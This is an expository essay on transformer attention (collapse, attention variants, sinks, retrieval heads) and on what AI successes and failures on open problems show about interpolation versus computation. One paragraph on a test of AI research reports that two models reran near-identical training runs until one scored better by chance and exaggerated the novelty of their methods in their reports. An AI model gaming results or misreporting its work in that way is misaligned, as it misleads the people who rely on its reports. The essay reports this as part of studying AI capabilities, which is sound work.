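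The 2021 theorem assumed that every token attends to every other. In *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved that collapse also occurs when tokens attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. Their bound on the speed of collapse is lower when attention is more focused or more local. They also proved that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, can prevent complete collapse with suitable value matrices, even without skip connections. This refuted the earlier claim that layer normalisation plays no role.

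Skip connections aren't always enough to prevent collapse either. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a finding that they prevent it only when combined with large weights. *Controllable AI* (2026) reproduces measurements in which Albert and Mamba both collapse sharply when the skip connection is close to zero and recover as it gets stronger. Mamba does not use softmax attention, so the problem isn't unique to softmax averaging. *Force without transmission* (2026) describes small transformers that collapsed after researchers weakened their skip connections. Adding a training penalty for the collapse did not reverse it.

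These results count against treating a transformer as only a stack of lookups or averages, since a deep stack of softmax averages tends to erase the differences between tokens. They do not show how much of a trained model's work happens in its deeper layers. Dong and colleagues separated the outputs of six-layer networks, trained on three small tasks, into paths through different numbers of attention layers. Paths through one layer did fairly well, while longer paths did little better than guessing. The researchers concluded that transformers behave like collections of shallow networks. But a short path can still rely on the network's depth, because its attention weights can depend on what earlier layers computed.

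### Fitting a line instead of an average

Other researchers have changed attention so that a single head's output can lie outside the convex hull of its value vectors. The most direct way is to replace the average with a local straight-line fit, as statisticians do to improve kernel regression near the edge of the data. An average is biased there because all the neighbours lie on one side, as when the query is 4 and every known key is lower.

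Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, built attention on this method. For a query q, the head finds the vector b and the matrix W that minimise

w₁‖v₁ − b − W(k₁ − q)‖² + … + wₙ‖vₙ − b − W(kₙ − q)‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here wᵢ is the usual similarity weight of item i, the matrix W describes how the values change as the keys change, and b is the prediction at the query, which the head returns. Fixing W at zero gives the ordinary weighted average. λ sets the penalty on steep slopes. In the example, the output is 4 when λ is 0, about 3.5 when it is 0.1, and about 2.9 when it is 1. As λ grows further, the output approaches 2.79.

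The result is still a sum of the values with weights that add up to one, but the weights can now be negative.

| Method | Weights on the values 1, 2 and 3 | Output for query 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian average, width 1 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.81 | 2.79 |
| Local straight-line fit, λ = 0 | −0.15, −0.70, 1.85 | 4 |
| Twice a sharp head minus a flat head | −0.33, −0.33, 1.67 | 4 |

The straight-line fit provably has a smaller error than the average when there are enough cases and the function is steep at the edge of the data. The proven advantage is small when the data has many dimensions. In 64 dimensions, the rates in the theorem imply that a thousandfold increase in cases would cut the error by about 33% for the line and 27% for the average.

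Fitting a line worked better in experiments than these rates suggest. In one test, untrained models had to predict values in sequences of 1,024 items, each divided into segments with different linear rules. Local Linear Attention improved as it saw more of a segment, while softmax attention did not, and the gap between them grew with the number of dimensions. A method that fitted one line to the whole sequence did better than Local Linear Attention only in the first segment, before the rule changed. Local Linear Attention also had the highest accuracy in a test of recalling values paired with given keys.

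The method is expensive because it solves a system of equations for every query. Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, replaced this step with a learned guess. A Parallax head returns

softmax average − Cρ.

The matrix C is the covariance of the values and keys under the softmax weights, a measure of how they vary together. The vector ρ, called the probe, is the token's current vector multiplied by an extra learned matrix. In the example, C is about 0.195, so a probe of −6.2 gives an output of 2.79 + 0.195 × 6.2, or 4. A probe of zero gives ordinary attention. Local Linear Attention calculates a suitable probe each time, whereas a Parallax model has to learn to produce one.

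The researchers trained language models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. At the larger size, Parallax lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.11 to 17.08 and raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.4% to 62.5%. At the smaller size, perplexity fell from 23.43 to 22.25. Giving the ordinary transformer the same number of extra parameters lowered its perplexity only to 23.36, so the added size explains little of the gain. A version of Parallax that used no more computation for attention than the ordinary transformer reached 22.49.

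Trained Parallax heads make heavy use of their ability to leave the hull. Their weights on individual values are often negative, and in the deepest layers they range from about −40 to 40. The gain depends on the optimiser, however. The results above used Muon. With the more established AdamW, perplexity at the smaller size fell only from 25.30 to 25.01 in one comparison and from 26.68 to 26.63 in another. In a version with a gate that could reduce the correction, training with AdamW cut the correction to about a quarter of its strength.

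Sargolzaei corrects the average with a second round of attention, which works on the difference between the layer's input and the first round's output. This round has its own learned matrices, and a gate controls how much of the correction to add. In small language models, the method lowered perplexity by about 6% on two collections of text, more than making the ordinary model wider did. But it raised perplexity by 9.6% in transformers that normalise each vector after adding to it, because the normalisation distorts the correction.

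### Attention with negative weights

A simpler approach is to allow negative weights without fitting anything. *Differential Transformer* (2024) subtracts one set of softmax weights from another:

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) V.

Here λ is a learned number that sets how much of the second set of weights to subtract from the first. If the first set puts all its weight on the value 3, the second puts all its weight on 2, and λ is 0.5, the result is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. The weights now add up to 0.5, so a later matrix can double the result to get 4. The design was meant to cancel noise, the weight that both sets give to irrelevant tokens.

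Cog Attention, which *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes, gives negative weights to items with negative scores. It applies softmax to the scores' absolute values, then gives each weight the sign of its original score. Scores of 2, −2 and 1 become weights of about 0.42, −0.42 and 0.16.

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained a differential transformer to find out why the design works. Its attention weights were generally less sparse than in ordinary attention, and a substantial share were negative. If the design only cancelled noise, most of the weights should have been near zero. They attribute the gains partly to this wider range of weights, and partly to less duplication between heads and smoother training.

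They then adapted existing models by subtracting a learned projection of a head's output from that output. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 60.2 to 64.2, compared with 61.9 for the best of the other training methods they tried. About nine tenths of the gain came from two benchmarks. If the projection is a plain matrix multiplication, the model's existing output matrix could absorb it. In that case, the change made a useful setting easier to learn but did not enlarge the set of possible outputs.

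Experiments by Skianis and colleagues give better evidence of when the hull limit matters. They used Backpack models, which store several fixed vectors for each word, roughly one per sense. A transformer computes the weights, but the prediction is a weighted sum of these fixed vectors, with no later layer to correct it. When "bank" appears in a financial text, softmax weights can make the river sense's contribution small but can't subtract it. Differential weights can be negative, and in one example the river sense got a weight of −0.50.

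| Model, about 70 million parameters | Perplexity with softmax weights | Perplexity with differential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 21.09 | 21.00 |
| Backpack | 24.60 | 23.52 |

Negative weights helped the Backpack far more than the ordinary transformer, as one would expect if a transformer's matrices can already subtract. Adding the two sets of weights instead of subtracting them achieved only 28% of the Backpack's gain, so most of that gain seems to come from the negative weights. But more freedom wasn't always better. Perplexity rose to 26.67 with no constraint on the weights, and was 24.72 with Cog Attention. The relative gain from differential weights also shrank from 4.4% to 2.5% in models with 350 million parameters.

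### Better regression or more computation

A head can compute, in the plain sense, without its output leaving the hull of its values. The head that returned 4/7 as the proportion of nouns stayed between its values, 0 and 1.

An output outside the range of the stored values wouldn't convince someone who regards interpolation as table lookup that the network is computing. A person who needs an entry just beyond the end of a printed table can double the last entry and subtract the one before it. For the values 1, 2 and 3, this gives 4. The arithmetic is about as simple as interpolation and uses the same stored entries, so it would be odd to call only one of them lookup.

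A straight-line fit is also limited because it assumes the function is locally straight. If the values in the example are the squares 1, 4 and 9, the Gaussian average for a query of 4 is 8.0 and the local line gives 13.7. The line is closer to the true value of 16, but the head is still not computing the square.

One test supports describing Local Linear Attention as better regression. The models read the starting positions of several items and a list of swaps, then had to identify which items ended up in given positions. This requires tracking the result of each swap, because the next one may move the same item again. Local Linear Attention did no better than softmax attention. Zuo and colleagues had expected this, because fitting a line adds only a fixed number of parallel operations to each layer, while the number of dependent steps grows with the list.

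Negative weights are a better candidate for a new kind of operation, but in a whole transformer they seem only to make an existing one easier to carry out. With them, one head can subtract "man" from "king" and add "woman", or represent a bank that is financial and definitely not beside a river. Ordinary transformers can already subtract by using several heads and their output matrices. At 70 million parameters, the differential version predicted text only slightly better than an ordinary transformer.

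## How concentrated attention is in trained models

Softmax attention can return one value almost unchanged or a plain average of all the values. Researchers can find out which of the two a trained head does by recording its attention weights while the model processes text.

Studies of attention concentration mostly use two measures. One is the smallest number of items that together hold 90% of the attention weight. The other is entropy, the negative sum of each weight times its natural logarithm. Equal weights on m items have an entropy of ln m, so raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of items. For the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, two items hold at least 90% of the weight, and the effective number is 2.3.

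### BERT's heads in 2020

Ramsauer and colleagues applied the first measure to BERT, which reads up to 512 tokens at once. For each head, they counted how many tokens held 90% of the attention weight, took the median over many texts, and used it to sort the heads into four classes. In the table, N is the number of tokens in the text.

| Class | Items holding 90% of the weight | With N = 512 | Where the class is common |
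|---|---|---|---|
| I | more than N/2 | more than 256 | the first layers |
| II | N/8 to N/2 | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | N/32 to N/8 | 17 to 64 | the last layers |
| IV | at most N/32 | 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

These counts are the basis for the finding that BERT's heads are mostly in metastable states, meaning they average over groups of items. Even a class IV head may be averaging 16 tokens, so the classes don't separate heads that pick one item from heads that blend a few.

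Class I heads are the hardest to describe as lookup. Ramsauer and colleagues proposed replacing them with averages whose weights depend only on a token's position. Such a head would need about 1,000 learned numbers to set its weights, compared with about 98,000 for an ordinary head.

They also followed a smaller BERT through 1.45 million training steps. Many heads in the middle layers moved into class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped sharply, and then hardly changed. The researchers could not tell whether this concentration was useful or a harmful accident. It may not be useful, because a head can concentrate on a token that carries almost no information. BERT's heads often put a lot of weight on markers such as the one that separates sentences, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

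### Weight on the first token

In current models, this weight usually goes to the first token in the text, which is often a marker that opens every text. Researchers call a token that attracts this weight an attention sink. According to the survey, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that many attention heads in Llama 3.1 models gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. This was true of 46% of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% of the 5,120 in the 70-billion model and 78% of the 16,128 in the 405-billion model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that, across several models, the 1,000 most common tokens filled about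 two thirds of the positions in ordinary text but received only 18% to 42% of the weight, mainly because so much went to the first token.

These heads score as highly concentrated on both measures, but they have not looked up anything useful. The first token's value is usually a short vector, so it adds little to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats this value as zero. If the first token has weight w, the head's output is then

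(1 − w) × (the weighted average of the other values).

With w = 0.9, the output is a tenth of that average, so a head can output almost nothing by putting most of its attention on the first token.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works like an "if-else" statement. It puts nearly all its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the first token otherwise. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

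"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that models learn attention sinks, which direct much of their attention to the first token, because too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors too similar, as in rank collapse. In its test on Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in a text, for example from "greatest" to "best", spread much further when the opening marker was removed. However, removing the marker can also break a model. In small models that had always seen it in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, so the Gemma comparison may partly reflect a malfunction. Small models trained on texts of different lengths provide better evidence. Those trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many.

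In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) measured how much each token contributes to the output, which can differ greatly from its attention weight. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are −0.1, 2 and 3. The output is −0.07 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.63. The token with weight 0.7 contributes −11% of the output, while the other two contribute 63% and 48%. When the values are vectors, the calculation uses the part of each weighted value that points in the output's direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 71% of the weight on average but contributed 14% of the output.

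The first token's small contribution still matters. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank its value to zero in most layers, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They also found that this value tends to point slightly away from the other tokens' values, and they suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many tokens that match the query only weakly. If they are right, the blend is useful because one value offsets the others, and a head that returned any single value would lose this effect.

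Many sink heads seem to do little, though. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching off the heads with the most weight on the first token had little effect, especially in deeper layers.

### Differences between layers and heads

Leaving out the first token makes attention look much less concentrated. Cunningham and Cirone measured an average entropy of 1.21 in Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to spreading attention equally over about three tokens. Without the first token, the entropy was 2.61, equivalent to about 14 tokens.

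Attention is most spread out in the early layers, as it was in BERT. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025) examined texts of 100,000 tokens, setting aside the first token and the most recent ones. In most heads, the top 256 tokens held most of the remaining weight, but every head in the first layer spread its weight more evenly. *Tactic* (2025) also found that earlier layers were less concentrated. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reported that attention entropy fell with depth in a few selected cases.

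Heads within one model can differ widely in how concentrated their attention is. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) compared heads that retrieve information from texts of about 64,000 tokens. One head had 90% of its attention weight on 21 tokens, while another had the same share spread over 24,621. The first would be in class IV by the BERT cut-offs, and the second in class II. The paper found that each head's degree of concentration was much the same at other text lengths.

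How concentrated a head's attention is can also change with the query. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found some heads whose entropy was always close to zero, meaning one token had almost all the weight, and others whose entropy varied between queries. In an example from *Tactic*, a model has written "The Answer is", and a head puts its weight on far fewer tokens when processing "Answer" than when processing "is". The same head may therefore select for some queries and average for others.

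The pattern also depends on the model family. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found that corresponding heads had very similar entropies in two Qwen3 models of different sizes with the same number of layers and heads, while a Llama 3.2 model had a different pattern. A percentage measured in one family may therefore not hold in another.

Concentrated heads often select tokens by position. *CRISP* (2026) notes that their attention weight tends to fall on the first token, on recent tokens or on tokens a fixed distance back. A head that always reads the previous token selects a single item without searching by content as an associative memory would, so it is more like a program reading from a known address.

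### Heads that copy

Some heads search by content and return what they find. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified such heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* with a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only this sentence answered. One needle was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, that nothing there beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

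The researchers counted a head as copying a token if the head put its largest weight on that token in the needle as the model wrote the same token in its answer. For example, a head copied "sandwich" if its largest weight was on "sandwich" in the needle when the model wrote "sandwich". A head's copy score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9.

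Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its score was above 0.1. They report that fewer than 5% of heads qualify, though their detailed results range from about 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied anything. After further training, for example on chat or on longer texts, mostly the same heads did the copying.

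When the researchers disabled the top 50 of these heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%. Disabling 50 randomly chosen heads did much less damage. With only some of the retrieval heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With more disabled, it gave fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach.

The effect of disabling retrieval heads depended on the task. In Mistral 7B, disabling them lowered scores by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles supplied in the prompt. On exam questions, disabling them made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training, but hurt performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues found that without these heads, the model missed important information in the question. Retrieval therefore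 seems to supply the inputs for longer chains of reasoning.

These experiments are strong evidence that trained models use some heads for retrieval in the plain sense. They don't show that the other 95% of heads average, because the score detects only one kind of selection and ignores how much weight the top token gets. A head with 5% of its weight on "sandwich" counts as copying if no other token has more, even though the rest of the weight also contributes to its output.

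### Retrieval without copying

A head may also attend to a relevant passage without copying any of its words. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads by giving models a question and a set of documents. They scored each head by the total weight that a question token gave to the documents containing the answer, averaged over the question's tokens. The model didn't have to write an answer, so a head could score well without copying.

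The top 32 query-focused heads in Llama 3.1 8B were identified using 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. Only 8 of them were also among the top 32 heads by copy score. Disabling the query-focused heads made the model fail almost completely on the needle test. Disabling the 32 copying heads did much less harm, which is surprising because the needle test was used to define them. This suggests that locating the right passage is a separate step that copying depends on.

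The researchers also used the heads for search, ranking passages by how much weight the heads gave them. On the chat histories, the top ten passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 79.2% for the better of two specialised search models.

The result partly supports the retrieval view, because these heads find items by their content. But the score adds up attention weight over a whole document, so a head can score well by blending hundreds of tokens from the right document. These heads may therefore find the right document without returning a stored item, and retrieval in the ordinary sense involves both.

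### Longer texts spread the weights

A head that selects one item in a short text may be unable to do so in a long one. Suppose the best match has a score 7 points above all the others, which are tied. With n items, its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e⁻⁷).

Each of the other items gets very little weight, but together they can get most of it.

| Number of items | Weight on the best match with a lead of 7 | Lead needed for a weight of 90% |
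|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 11.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 16.0 |

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that for softmax attention to stay concentrated on one item, that item's lead in score over the others has to grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Methods that give distant items exactly zero weight can avoid this problem, and so can applying softmax to only the k highest scores, as *DashAttention* (2026) proves.

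Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if all the scores in ordinary softmax attention stay within a fixed range, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. They also proved that the scores in every layer of a transformer with a finite vocabulary stay within such a range, so its attention can't stay concentrated on a few items indefinitely.

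How soon this matters depends on the head. The researchers gave Gemma 7B a computer program of about 4,000 tokens as input and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest scores. The average gap was 5.8, so any one of 4,000 tokens could receive at most about 8% of the weight. The largest gap was 32.7, enough to put 90% of the weight on one token among more than ten trillion.

They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put nearly all its weight on the right item at those sizes, but its weights spread out as the sets grew beyond them. When they asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, the entropy of its attention weights rose with the length of the list.

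Lowering the temperature to zero would concentrate the weights again, but Veličković and colleagues warn that it can make a trained model less accurate, because in a larger set the wrong item may have the top score. This complicates the thought experiment of sharpening a head to see whether its average was a blurred record or a useful result, because a head can do worse when sharpened even if its task is to pick one item.

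### Testing what the spread does

Measuring attention weights can't show what a model does with the result. A concentrated head may copy the token it attends to, discard it or change it into something else, as when a successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday". A head with spread-out weights may compute a useful average, like the midpoints in clock-face addition, return a prototype (the typical member of a group of similar items) or let in noise. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to change the weights and see how the model's answers change.

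Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *DYSCO*, building on the query-focused heads. They first gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to trace a path, which meant finding the one connection that led onwards at each step. The model chose the right next step almost every time in short texts, but only about 20% of the time in texts of 32,000 tokens.

The query-focused heads still ranked the right connection among the top 5% at most steps, even in the long texts. But the weight they gave it fell sharply, roughly in line with the model's accuracy. One would expect this if the heads still found the right item but the many other items drew weight away from it. The two declines could also have had a common cause, so the researchers intervened.

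Before the model wrote each token, the method used the query-focused heads to identify the most relevant tokens in the text. It then added log β to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their attention weights by β before softmax normalizes all the weights to sum to one. With β = 2, for example, a token with 10% of the attention would rise to about 18% if it were the only one boosted. The model's parameters did not change.

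Shifting weight onto the selected tokens improved Qwen3-8B's scores by up to 25% (relative) on two demanding tests with texts of 128,000 tokens. If the original spread of attention had been a carefully computed average, this shift should have made the answers worse, as it would in clock-face addition. The improvement suggests that in long texts, at least part of the spread is noise that interferes with retrieval.

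This result doesn't rule out that some of the spread in attention is useful. Ye and colleagues changed every head at once, so the intervention may have harmed some useful averaging while helping retrieval more. They also raised the scores of up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so each head could still blend many tokens.

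## What success on new problems shows

If a language model only interpolates between stored examples, it should do well on problems close to its training data and badly on problems far from it. Researchers can test this prediction without looking inside the model by giving it unsolved problems. By late 2026, AI systems had proved several famous conjectures, but in one test two leading models failed to match a training method that human researchers had recently invented.

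### What behaviour can decide

Behaviour alone can't show whether a system is a lookup table, since no hour-long conversation could reveal that Block's machine is one. Its tapes would even contain new mathematics, because any proof short enough to type in an hour appears in some sensible conversation.

If a system gives more correct answers than it has room to store, it must produce some of them in another way. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by John Morris and colleagues, *How much do language models memorize?*, as evidence that language models have limited storage. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over a training set of 15 trillion tokens, that is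 about 0.002 bits per token, so the model could keep only a tiny part of the set word for word.

This rules out a table of the whole training set, but a model could still store a small selection and interpolate within it. To test that possibility, researchers need problems whose answers are not close to anything stored. Millière and Buckner warn that models can pass ordinary tests for the wrong reasons, because similar questions were in the training data or because a superficial cue correlates with the right answer. Open problems in mathematics largely avoid both worries, because nobody has written down the answers, and a superficial cue might help a model guess whether a conjecture is true but would not give it a valid proof.

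### Proofs that nobody had written

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about puzzles like the following. Each region of a map needs a colour, and each rule links two regions so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, finding it is easy, because a solver can try each colour for one region and follow the rules to the rest. But suppose the best colouring may break a few rules. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some colouring satisfies almost every rule from puzzles in which every colouring breaks almost every rule. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.)

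The proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages about it from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here turns a message into a longer string so that errors are easier to detect. One standard choice is the long code, which lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. Moshkovitz said that the new code was neither the long code nor the short code, a known alternative.

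Few people are better placed to judge whether the construction is new. However, she was writing on the night of the release, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She complained that it uses earlier results without explaining why they apply, so it was not yet clear how much of the proof came from them.

Later that month, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Leaving aside smaller factors, the new algorithm takes time

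2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

The refutation is awkward for the lookup view because researchers had assumed the hypothesis for decades and derived many other results from it. A system that blended the contents of those papers would have kept the assumption. Aaronson gives a similar example from the October release. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation if it could consult the right source of classical information. The AI proof shows that it could, which Aaronson calls the opposite of what most researchers expected.

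A sceptic can reply that the models interpolate between methods, not opinions, and that familiar methods can lead to a surprising conclusion. Some evidence suggests that these results could have been reached with existing ideas. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

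Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. According to the conjecture, computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing a similar quantity, the determinant. The two proofs establish different minimum amounts of work.

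But people also often make the same discovery at about the same time, and they too build on earlier methods. If building on earlier methods makes a proof mere interpolation, then most human mathematics is interpolation as well.

### Puzzles and games with unfamiliar rules

For years, results on Chollet's ARC-AGI tests seemed to support his view that language models retrieve and interpolate. By December 2026, AI systems did well on all of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year, and that four teams passed 85%. On the games of ARC-AGI-3, the winning team scored 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not bound by the competition's hardware limits, reached 100% with a special setup.

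Practice on similar puzzles may explain the scores on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to explain this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, whose agents learn a game while playing it. They form a hypothesis about the game's rules and test it with a short series of moves. They also keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code to consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training its weights on the test games.

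The files work as a lookup table, but the agents write the entries during the game, so the system retrieves rules it first had to discover. Some versions used weights with extra reinforcement learning, so practice on other tasks may have taught the system how to explore. Even then, exploring would be a general method, as with GPT-6 Astra.

### An invention the models did not match

Failures on unfamiliar problems are the best evidence for the lookup view. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) cites an Apple study in which reasoning models showed "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. The essay contrasts these models with an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026.

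*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique for language models that matched one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

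Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and when the methods were compared after similar training time, it achieved 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports exaggerated how new their methods were.

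This is close to what the lookup view predicts, since the models had no stored solution and got a poor result with the nearest methods they knew. But the researchers also tested models that had access to the solution. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, partly rebuilt the method and did best, though it still fell short of the published result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. If missing knowledge were the only problem, these models should have succeeded. Owen and Bye conclude that models are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as their ability to come up with them.

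The test covered one invention and compared the models with a paper whose method had worked. Many human attempts to improve on a strong training method also fail, and nobody knows how often a human team with the same time and equipment would match SDPO.

AI systems could refute a long-standing hypothesis but couldn't improve a training method. Distance from the training data doesn't explain this difference either, but feedback may. A proof checker gives a definite answer on every attempt, whereas a training run takes hours of computing and its result depends partly on chance. The ARC-AGI-3 paper similarly held that reasoning models do best where they have enough knowledge and get exact feedback. A model that relied on both knowledge and feedback would fail on some problems close to its training data and succeed on some distant ones.

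### Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers can estimate which training texts affected an answer, instead of judging from the problem alone whether it is new. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this with influence functions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from their training data. They compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

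For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical problems, the most influential documents often showed how to solve problems of that type, with a formula or a piece of code. They usually did not contain the answer or the results of the intermediate steps. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to other slope problems.

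So the same model may come close to lookup when it names a capital city and use a general method when it calculates a slope. However, the study's influence functions give only approximate estimates, and the answers could have appeared in training data outside the sample. Applying a method to new numbers is computation, even if the model retrieved the method itself, as in Chollet's database of programs.

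### The dispute over a compiler

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written a C compiler in Rust. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. Anthropic described it as a clean-room version, meaning that Claude had no access to the source code of existing compilers while writing it.

Jeremy Howard, who teaches the fast.ai deep learning course, rejected this description in a podcast interview released in March. Claude's training data contained the source code of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools that Chris Lattner created, and many programs based on it. In Howard's view, Claude had interpolated between existing compilers and existing Rust programs, which is like rewriting a story in another author's style. His best evidence was that Claude's compiler repeated one of LLVM's design choices, which Lattner now considers a mistake. According to Howard,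 no other compiler had made the same choice.

Teachers use shared mistakes to detect copying for the same reason. Programmers working independently are much less likely to arrive at the same bad design than the same good one. If Howard is right about this detail, at least part of the design came from LLVM, though not necessarily the whole program. A compiler has thousands of parts that must work together, and averaging the text of two compilers would produce a program that doesn't run. The model had to adapt the borrowed design to fit Rust's rules.

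Howard accepts that models can creatively combine what people already know. He compares a model outside its training data to a curve that fits its data points well but shoots off in odd directions beyond them. He says he often sees a model go from clever to hopeless when his research takes it into unfamiliar territory. He also reports mathematicians' view that AI solutions to open problems had come from combining closely related human results. The interview came out months before the proofs of October and November.

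### What would count against interpolation

Howard's view is testable if it means that models can't design anything people haven't already designed many times. In that case, the code in the Unique Games proof is a counterexample, if Moshkovitz is right that it is new. A defender could reply that the model interpolated between older codes at a more abstract level. But if combining any ideas at any level of abstraction counts as interpolation, no proof could be evidence against the view. Howard says there are so many ways to interpolate between all the texts in the training data that nobody yet knows the limits.

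Researchers could fix the distance in advance by training a model on data without any compilers or discussion of how to build them, but with the definition of C and plenty of other Rust programs. If the model could still write a working compiler, Howard's explanation would be wrong for that model. If it failed, the missing texts would have been essential, though perhaps only because they contained a method that people also have to learn. The experiment would be very expensive, and removing every trace of compilers would be difficult because they are so common on the web.

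Researchers could run a version of this test with fewer resources by inventing a programming language with unusual rules, keeping it secret and asking a model to write a compiler for it. They would also need a second invented language that is closer to existing ones but just as hard for human programmers, because a worse result on the unusual language might otherwise only mean that it is harder. A model that interpolates should do much worse on the unusual language, while one with a general method for building compilers should do only slightly worse.

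Epoch AI's experiment is a test of this kind, because the models' training ended before the SDPO paper appeared. Repeating it with many inventions and newer models would show whether the failure was typical. Influence estimates would also help to separate the explanations, because a successful design that depended mainly on a few very similar documents would support Howard's view even if it looked new.

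### From a whole system to one attention step

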